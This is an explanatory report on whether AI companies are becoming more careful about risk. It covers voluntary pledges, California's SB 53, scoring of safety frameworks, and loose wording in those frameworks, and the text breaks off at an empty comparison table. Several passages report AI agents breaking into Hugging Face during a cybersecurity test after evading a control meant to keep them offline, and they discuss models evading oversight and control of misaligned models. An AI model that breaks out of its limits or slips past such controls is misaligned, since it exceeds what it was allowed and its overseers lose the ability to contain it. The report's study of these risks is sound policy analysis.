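# Industry responses to AI risk: judging whether companies are becoming more careful

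## What counts as care, and which companies are judged

Industry responses to AI risk are the steps companies take, or promise to take, to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. They include public pledges, written safety policies, tests, disclosures, delayed releases, and fixes made after something goes wrong. In the United States, where Congress has not agreed on a general AI safety law, much of the public's protection depends on these steps.

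This report judges two groups of companies, developers and deployers. Developers train AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Deployers use AI models in their own products or operations, as a bank does when a chatbot answers its customers. Some companies do both. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models and builds them into its search engine, so it could be careful in one role and careless in the other.

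The harms at issue range from everyday to extreme. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a set of pledges that companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, covers bias and discrimination as well as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers only severe harms. The law's text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model giving expert help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

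Only the most advanced models raise worries on that scale at present, which is why so many policies refer to frontier models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models that qualify change as AI improves, and policies define the term in different ways. Under SB 53, a model qualifies if its training, including later rounds of adjustment, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The White House pledges instead compared models with one another. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, record that the first version, in July 2023, applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. A company some way behind the leaders could have signed it without taking on any obligations for its next model. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the signing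 company's own best.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) provides a convenient list of developers to judge. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and it has a panel of experts grade companies on safety. The July 2026 edition covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. Pledges also cover companies outside this list. The 16 companies that signed the White House text include Adobe, Apple, Palantir and Salesforce, and some of the promises fit some of the signers badly. One promise concerns the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could use to run a copy of it. Wang and colleagues point out that this promise makes little sense for a company that largely does not develop models.

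### The main kinds of response

This section describes the responses in the order they apply to a new model. Before training starts, the developer may have made a pledge, which is a public promise to a government or the public about its conduct that it has no legal duty to keep. It may also have a safety framework, which is its published policy on how it finds, measures and limits severe risks from its models. Frameworks usually set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that call for stronger safeguards. For example, a developer might tighten security once a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A good framework would also state a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company says it will accept, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity.

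Some frameworks include a pause commitment, which is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards are inadequate. But some contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards when rivals do not apply similar ones.

When the model is nearly ready, the developer tests it and may also have people outside the company test it. By this stage, employees are often using the model for their own work. This internal deployment carries risks too, since a model can evade oversight inside a company as well as outside it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess those risks. If the tests go badly, the developer may delay the release. When it releases the model, it publishes a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. After release, the developer has failures to admit and fix.

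A deployer did not train the model and usually cannot change much about it, but it chooses which model to buy, what the model may do without a person's approval, and what happens to a customer harmed by the model. SB 53 uses "deploy" differently, to mean a developer making a model available to others.

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is an industry association of large AI developers that works on safety practice. A rating is a published score or grade that compares companies on a fixed list of indicators, as in the Future of Life Institute's index.

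### Promises, conduct and results

Care can show in what a company promises, what it does, and what results. People tend to take a new policy as a sign of new behaviour, and new behaviour as a sign of fewer accidents. OpenAI's record is a good reason to doubt these inferences. The company signed the White House pledges, which include a promise to test models for dangerous cyber abilities, and Wang and colleagues gave it the highest score of the 16 signers on public evidence of keeping them. Its conduct also looked strong. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment, citing a broad set of tests and varied work with outside testers, based on evidence up to June 3. That month, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

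One break-in does not make the testing worthless, since OpenAI might have had more accidents without it. But a company can improve its tests of what a model can do while neglecting the security of the place where it runs them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before the break-in and that the company ignored them.

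Promises can also fail to affect conduct for more mundane reasons. Often the wording is too vague to violate. In the White House text, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would violate that. It may also be that nobody is checking. Wang and colleagues gave 11 of the 16 signers a zero on the promise to protect model weights, but a zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe.

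The levels also differ in how much an outsider can see. Promises are public by design. Conduct is only partly visible, mostly where the company has chosen to show it. Results are the hardest to judge, because severe accidents are rare and a company may go years without one through luck or because few people use its models. Incident reports are of limited help. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's yearly summaries, due from January 2027, will be anonymous. The summaries may show whether the industry is having more accidents, but not which companies are having them.

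### More careful than before, and careful enough

"More careful" also has two meanings, and a company can meet one without meeting the other. It can mean that the company takes more care than it used to, and old documents are often enough to establish that. Or it can mean that the company's safeguards have caught up with the dangers of what its models can now do, which depends on how fast the models are changing.

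AI models are changing very fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and the agent may finish them much faster than a person would. The 50% is an average across tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the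 rest.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the tasks that the best models can manage grow about tenfold in length in a year (12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 ≈ 10). A developer that doubles its safety testing over the same year is more careful than it was, but its testing has fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level relative to the length of task its models can handle.

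The tenfold yearly growth rate looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size in the 3.6-month doubling time would put yearly growth somewhere between eightfold and thirteenfold. The time horizons of individual models are less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

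The meaning of a tenfold rise is less clear. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's best models are well past that easier range, so their recent doublings are not easy gains. Still, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and a model that can handle software jobs ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous.

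Testing doesn't necessarily have to grow tenfold to keep up, then. Checking whether a model can help make a pathogen might cost about the same this year as last. But stronger models are also harder to test. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the full title of their November post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A developer could double its spending on tests and still test less adequately, knowing less about its newest model than it knew about the one before.

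Judging adequacy requires a standard for how much risk is acceptable. A company's risk tolerance ought to provide one, but the documents often fall short. The Future of Life Institute found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lack numerical thresholds. Outsiders then have to bring their own standard, so the question of adequacy is more open to dispute than the first question, though it matters more to anyone whom a failure would hurt.

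### Soft tools and binding law

Most of the pressure on companies to take care has come from soft governance tools, such as pledges, codes, standards, reporting schemes and ratings. Unlike binding law, these tools carry no legal penalty of their own. The case for them is that they are quick and flexible. Companies can try different ways of meeting a goal and can follow one approach in several countries. Soft tools can also be surprisingly durable. Wang and colleagues note that the US government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the voluntary pledges.

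The argument against voluntary commitments is that a company can sign one and then do little or nothing. Wang and colleagues add that signing may give an illusion of action. Politicians often present such commitments as a step toward law, and the 2023 pledges were to last until regulation covered the same subjects. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that the accord President Trump and AI executives signed in September 2026 has no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that its text nonetheless allows that turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time.

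SB 53 mixes the two. It requires each large developer of frontier models, meaning one with yearly revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow the ones it has published. California's Attorney General can then seek a civil penalty, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of these developers. A developer may also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

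The main instruments since 2023, in order of date:

- July 2023, White House pledges: seven developers accept eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies join by July 2024.
- May 2024, Seoul commitments: 16 companies vow to publish safety frameworks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported.
- July 2025, EU code of practice: a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.
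- September 2025, California's SB 53: a state law that makes large developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks.
- September 2026, White House accord: six companies sign a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", in Duball's account.

### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with companies' promises, which are easy to find, and then examine their conduct and results, which are better evidence of care but harder to find.

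1. List the company's pledges and look for public evidence that it kept each one.
2. Read its safety framework beside the earlier versions, and note which thresholds or pause commitments have changed or gone.
3. For a particular release, find out what the developer tested, who did the testing and what the system card disclosed.
4. Find out who has the power to stop a release, and whether anyone has ever used it.
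5. After a failure, look at how soon the company told the people affected and what it repaired.
6. If the company is a deployer, examine its own use of AI, since a careful supplier does not make a careful customer.
7. Turn to ratings after that, when it is possible to tell which of these things a grade measures.
8. Where conduct has improved, ask whether public scrutiny caused the change or the company would have made it anyway.
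9. Compare the soft governance tools by whether practice improved under them.
10. Give separate answers on whether the company takes more care than before and whether it takes enough.

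## Checking whether companies kept their public pledges

It is hard to tell whether a company has kept a loosely worded pledge. The usual solution is to break the pledge into yes-or-no questions, then look for evidence on each one for every company that signed. Wang and colleagues did this for the 2023 White House pledges. Anyone checking a newer pledge can reuse most of their method while avoiding a few of its problems.

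### Turning a pledge into a score sheet

The first step is to split the pledges into items that can be scored separately. Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 items, with two to seven per commitment. They took the wording of each item directly from the pledge, which keeps scorers from judging companies on promises they never made. For example, the sentence about trust and safety teams became four items: whether the company empowers such a team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

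The pledges are often vaguely worded, though, so each item also needs a written rule for passing. To pass on trust and safety, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Wang and colleagues wrote that rule themselves, and someone else could reasonably write a stricter or looser one.

The next step is to set a cut-off date for evidence, so that the companies scored last don't get extra months to improve. Wang and colleagues used evidence up to December 31, 2024. Companies still had different amounts of time to act because they signed on different dates. The first seven signers had about 17 months, while Apple, which signed in July 2024, had about five.

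Wang and colleagues counted as evidence only what a company had published about itself, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They argue that this is fairer because each company controls its own score. But if a newspaper catches a company breaking its promise, the score can't fall as a result. Conduct that worked against a pledge didn't lower the score either. Meta passed the item on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company that passed therefore did something of the kind it promised, but it may have done the opposite elsewhere.

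Finally, two people should score everything separately. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 items, and two of them each gave all 480 scores, recording a source and a quotation every time. The two agreed on 363 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people marking yes-or-no items at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the pledges.

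Publishing the disagreements item by item helps show which parts of a pledge need rewriting. Wang and colleagues released a reason and any sources for each final score, so readers can check any score they doubt.

### How the 16 signers scored

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 items (83.3%), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple scored lowest, with four (13.3%). Commitments with more items count for more in that average. Weighting all eight equally lowers it only slightly, to 49%.

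Companies did best where publishing information also helps them sell a product. All 16 described what their models can do, but far fewer could show that they had done less visible work. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the item on sharing information with the government, and only they had red-teamed their models (deliberately attacked them to find weaknesses) across all the dangers named in the pledge. Salesforce had run 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no credit, because nothing it published showed that the exercises covered misuse, harm to society and national security.

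The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. This gap is only weak evidence that joining the Forum makes a company more careful, because part of it comes from the scoring itself. Amazon, for example, passed two items on information sharing because it belongs to the Forum. Two items out of 30 are worth 6.7 percentage points, so such credit for membership could account for up to a fifth of the 34-point gap.

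The rest may depend more on which companies joined. The Forum's members include most of the leading American developers, and the White House wrote its pledges with such companies in mind. All six members were also among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. Those seven averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business already fitted the pledges better.

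### Checking two of the averages

The score for protecting model weights is the study's most striking result, and Wang and colleagues give two different figures for it. The commitment has three items: secure storage, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft passed two of the three (66.7%), Amazon and Google passed one (33.3%), and the text lists eleven companies at zero. The average is then

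(3 × 66.7 + 2 × 33.3 + 11 × 0) ÷ 16 = 16.7%,

which matches the 17% in the abstract. But the results section gives 22.9%.

The difference is due to Palantir. The text counts it among the eleven companies that scored zero, but the score table gives it 100%, because the authors judged that it doesn't develop frontier models and passed it by default. That 100 raises the total from 266.7 to 366.7, and dividing by 16 gives 22.9%. Neither score seems right for a company that has no frontier weights to protect. The finding still holds without Palantir, and 22.9% understates it. The other 15 companies average 17.8%, and ten of them showed no public evidence at all.

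Default passes had a larger effect on scores for watermarking, the commitment to mark AI-made images and sound so that people can recognize them. The average score was 92.2%, and 14 of the 16 companies scored 100%. But eight companies passed automatically because they didn't make models that produce images or sound. Of the other eight, six scored 100%, Stability AI scored 75% and Apple scored zero, for an average of 84.4% (Wang and colleagues report 83.9%). That is still the best result for any of the eight commitments, so the companies deserve some credit.

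Automatic passes can raise a single company's score a lot. Palantir passed 14 of the 30 items in the score table, or 47%. Seven of those passes were automatic, four for watermarking and three for weights. Palantir passed seven of the 23 items that applied to it, or 30%. Across all the companies, removing the automatic passes for these two commitments lowers the average from 53% to about 50%. Most of these passes went to companies outside the Forum, so removing them would also widen the gap between members and non-members. A new score sheet should have a third mark, "not applicable", and leave items with that mark out of the average.

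### What a zero or a pass can prove

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero on another could still be keeping that commitment without publishing evidence of it.

What a company's silence suggests depends on the item. A company has a decent reason not to describe how it watches for disloyal employees, and Anthropic was the only one to disclose such a program. Companies have much less reason to hide a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report flaws, because a bounty that nobody knows about attracts no reports. Eight companies scored zero on that commitment, most likely because they had no suitable program. Even on model weights, at least one company publicly met each of the three items, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

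A company's own account isn't enough to show that it kept its pledges. Salesforce said it had kept the promise on outside reporting because it had a bug bounty, but it didn't say that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing facts about its models as sharing information, but Wang and colleagues rejected this because the item was about information beyond what is public. They praise a page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken. Such a page saves a checker a lot of searching, though it doesn't prove that the steps were enough.

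A pass shows that a company does something it promised to do, but the company may have been doing it before it made the pledge. Salesforce passed on protecting children because of its role in a task force, and the source for that role dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed. The researchers' search script also looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, about six months before the first pledges.

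Wang and colleagues have no scores from before the pledges, so their study can't show that the pledges changed anything. Testing that would require scoring the same 30 items on evidence from before each company signed, then comparing the change in scores with that at similar companies that didn't sign. It would take less work to do what Wang and colleagues suggest for future pledges, which is to have companies report after six months on what they did about each commitment.

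Even a perfect score would leave out important conduct, because the pledges have gaps. Soon after the first signing, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text doesn't cover how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, or how a company should decide whether to give a model's weights away. A developer could keep its pledge by testing a model as promised, even if it found something alarming and released the model anyway.

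### The Seoul promise

The commitments that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check in one respect. Their central promise was to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France in February 2025, and anyone can see whether a company has published one.

In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework. Ten of them were among the 16 original Seoul signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had published only a draft, so a strict count would be nine. The six signers that had not published a framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. All six Forum members from the White House study had published one, but IBM and Inflection, which signed both sets of pledges, had not.

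About six in ten signers kept the promise more or less on time, and some of the others may have published since. Late publication is harder to interpret, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework whether or not they promised to. A company that first published one in 2026 may have been responding more to the law than to its Seoul pledge. The count also doesn't measure quality, and a company could have met the deadline with a framework that commits it to very little.

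### The September 2026 accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest pledge, an accord, at the White House on September 29, 2026. President Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 pledges and scored well on them, did not sign the accord.

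Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the clearest account of its four points, which the accord presents as layers of control:

1. The company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they behave, in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
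2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, though the accord has no enforcement mechanism.

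Wang and colleagues recommend that a pledge be precise, targeted and verifiable, and these are good tests for the accord. The accord is only partly precise. Whether a company has an outside auditor is a clear yes-or-no question, and most of the 2023 text is less clear than that. But the accord's first point calls for "robust internal controls", and people could reasonably disagree about which controls are robust. An auditor with no agreed standard has the same difficulty.

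The accord does better on targeting. It addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, and most of the six plainly do. Nvidia is the exception, since its main business is selling the chips that the others use. Still, the fit is much closer than in 2023, when Adobe and Palantir signed the same promises as OpenAI.

The four points are weakest on verifiability. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the points gives the public a right to read their findings. An outsider may be able to confirm that an auditor exists without learning whether the controls work. Having an auditor is an improvement on the 2023 pledges, which had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies carried them out, but it mostly benefits the board.

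#### The case for and against it

Supporters of the accord argue that the government should work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president made this case on the day. Trump added that the models are so complex that outsiders find it hard to get into them. Another argument is that six companies can revise a short accord faster than Congress can amend a law. Duball quotes the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who said technological change had made an earlier set of ideas for AI legislation obsolete. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

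Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when other people bear much of the harm from an accident. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the risks. The accord changes none of these. A company that skips the audit saves money and time, and no one can penalize it under the accord.

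A second objection is that the accord may add little. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the signers already followed several of its practices, including the internal controls in the first point. Those controls had not always worked. For example, the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in had got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the open internet. If the accord does any good, it will probably be through the second and third points, which have people check whether the controls work.

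The people involved also disagree about how much the accord settles. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called it a start. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more like the end of the matter, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both views could prove right, but only if the companies do what they signed.

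#### Signs of action since

There was little to check for two months, until the White House reported that officials from its AI task force had met the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

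The dates fix one of the accord's faults, since a promise without a deadline is hard to break. But in early December they were still plans. Checking them in January will require a score sheet, and one that stays close to the accord's own terms could look like this:

| Point | Yes-or-no item | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Does the company monitor its models' capabilities and behavior in both training and use? | A policy or system card that describes the monitoring at each stage |
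| Internal checks | Does a team inside the company test whether the controls work and follow up on problems? | A document that names the team and its duties |
| Outside audit | Has the company hired an independent auditor to assess the controls? | The auditor's name, what it may examine and its other business with the company |
| Board oversight | Does an independent board committee receive the auditors' reports? | The committee's charter and a list of its members |

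The best time to first fill in the checklist is before the deadlines pass, because that provides the baseline the 2023 study lacked. OpenAI, for example, already had a Safety and Security Committee by the end of 2024. If it passes the fourth item in January because of that committee, the accord did not cause the pass. A newly hired auditor would be better evidence of the accord's effect, particularly at a company that had never let one in before.

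## Reading a company's safety framework and tracking its revisions

Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, who will need criteria to check them against. Until the industry settles on common standards, the most detailed text available is usually the company's own safety framework. Companies revise these frameworks often, and anyone who keeps the old versions can track which promises have changed.

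### What a good framework contains

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, take their standard from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, an organization that rates how companies manage AI risk. Besides rules on who makes decisions and who checks them, they look for four things:

1. A list of risks, with reasons for leaving others out, a way of finding new ones, and an account of how each risk could turn into harm.
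2. A risk tolerance, such as "at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people" (an invented figure).
3. Thresholds, each paired with safeguards of a stated strength.
4. A pause commitment, for cases where the company can't make the safeguards strong enough.

The risk tolerance matters most, because the rest of the framework depends on it. A company that states no tolerance still accepts some risk, but outsiders have to guess how much from the safeguards it picks. They also can't tell whether a later revision raised that amount. Thresholds should also leave a safety margin, since a model may gain a dangerous ability sooner than expected.

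### One threshold and its safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides an example. The wording comes from version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as its latest when it updated its policy page on December 2. In plain words, the pair is:

- **Threshold:** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with catastrophic results.
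- **Safeguards:** Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, at least as robust as its first set. Only trusted users get exemptions. The company keeps searching for jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards), partly by paying outsiders to find them, and it guards the model's weights against theft.
- **Test of success:** There is a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights.
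- **If the safeguards fall short:** Anthropic expects to keep meeting the test but "cannot make guarantees". The entry does not call for a pause.

This pair is better than most because it identifies the attackers and sets a minimum for the classifiers that Anthropic can't quietly lower in a later version. But a lot depends on the word "significantly", which isn't quantified, and Anthropic itself judges whether the argument is strong.

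Some thresholds have numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a large part of the cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of 9 times. A year at double the pace would bring two normal years of progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. To apply the threshold, someone still has to estimate the normal pace and decide how much of the change is due to AI.

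### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies, including all ten Seoul signers that METR had counted as publishing one. They used 65 criteria, each weighted by importance, in four equally weighted groups. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. They published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

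One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. This is a weaker check than the one Wang and colleagues used for the White House pledges, where two people scored every item separately. Without an agreement rate, readers can't tell how much two independent scorers would have disagreed.

The table leaves out the governance scores, which make up the remaining quarter of each overall score.

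| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
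| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% |

The order at the top depends on whether governance is included. Averaging only the three groups in the table puts OpenAI first with 33% and Anthropic second with 29%. G42, an Emirati company, drops from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, so G42's rank warrants some extra caution.

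Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose an ambitious standard, based on industries with decades of practice. They also scored only what the frameworks contain, so a company with good habits but a sparse document scores badly. The low scores therefore don't mean that companies do only a fifth of what they should. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

#### Identifying risks

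Most companies watch for two to four kinds of risk, usually including cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Very few explain why they left others out. The biggest gap is in finding risks that nobody has listed yet, where nine of the twelve companies scored zero and none scored above 10%.

Meta and xAI gave the best descriptions of how a harm might happen. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI breaks into a well-defended company network and steals its secrets with no human help. xAI lists five steps by which AI could help someone design a biological or chemical weapon. This detail lets outside experts argue with the company about which steps a model makes easier.

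#### Analyzing risks

No company gave a risk tolerance with both a probability and a severity. OpenAI came fairly close on severity, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't give the probability it would accept. Its threshold for severe harm is also high. An accident that killed 500 people would fall below it, but would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 if it happened in one of the ways the law covers.

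xAI's figures were lower, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They covered only misuse, though, and xAI set no tolerance for losing control of a model.

Measurable targets were even rarer for safeguards against misuse, and no company scored above 10% on setting them. Stelling and colleagues give an example of such a target, a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. That rule is specific enough for a company to fail, though the figure would mean little without a standard set of attacks.

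#### Treating risks

Companies scored highest on safeguards, mostly because they can borrow from the older field of computer security. Amazon got 74% for its security measures, which it describes over nearly three pages that name specific encryption standards, while xAI and Naver got zero. The median score for keeping control of a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, was only 6%. Companies mostly described research they were doing on this problem, which is understandable because nobody has a proven method, but it leaves them without a safeguard to pair with the threshold.

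### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues define a "peer ceiling" as the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice found anywhere in the industry on every criterion. They use it to respond to the objection, often made to critics who ask for better frameworks, that better ones aren't practical yet.

The following example uses OpenAI's and Meta's real scores on three of the criteria, with invented weights.

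| Criterion | Weight | OpenAI | Meta | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear targets for security | 40% | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| Clear targets for safeguards against misuse | 40% | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Promise to stop if safeguards fail | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weighted score | | 44% | 44% | 70% |

OpenAI's score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 44, and Meta's is also 44. A company that adopted the better of their practices on each criterion would score 0.4 × 75 + 0.4 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70. So each could gain 26 points by copying a practice the other had already published.

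Across all twelve companies and 65 criteria, the highest score a company could reach by copying the others is 54%, three times the median. The figure is 47% for identifying risks, 39% for analyzing them and 54% for treating them. The low figure for analysis suggests that copying won't be enough there and that someone must first develop better methods.

The ceiling probably overstates what companies could easily achieve. Taking the highest of twelve scores tends to pick out scores that were too generous. Also, 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in AI capabilities, and a company can more easily promise strict safeguards for dangerous models if it doesn't expect to build one soon. Still, even a much lower ceiling would leave most companies with room to improve.

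### Spotting weak wording

A quick way to test a promise is to imagine a news report that the company broke it. "The company will test its models every three months" passes, because a reporter could write that the company skipped its spring tests. "The company may consider pausing" fails, because nothing the company did would break it. Four kinds of wording tend to fail this test.

The easiest loophole to find is the word "may" where a firm promise would use "will". xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". That wording leaves xAI free to keep the system running in any circumstances.

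Undefined words are harder to notice when they sound serious. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe". Other companies refer to "meaningful uplift" (uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker) but don't explain how much is meaningful.

Some frameworks promise safeguards that don't exist yet. Google DeepMind said it was "actively researching approaches" for models that reach its highest level of misalignment risk. This is honest, but a reader can't judge whether the safeguard will work or be ready in time.

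The most important clauses to find are those that weaken a commitment depending on what competitors do, and they may not mention competitors. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same damage, Meta's model wouldn't meet that condition. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework was more explicit. If a rival had a dangerous model without similar safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", though it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

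Flexible wording is sometimes reasonable, because a company that names one exact test may be stuck with it after researchers find a better one. It makes sense to be flexible about methods and firm about results, so the word "may" is most harmful in sentences about whether the company will act at all.

### Comparing versions side by side

Weak wording is easier to see next to the stronger wording it replaced. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. xAI replaced its February 2025 draft with a final version in August, and Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 to 3.0.

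| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
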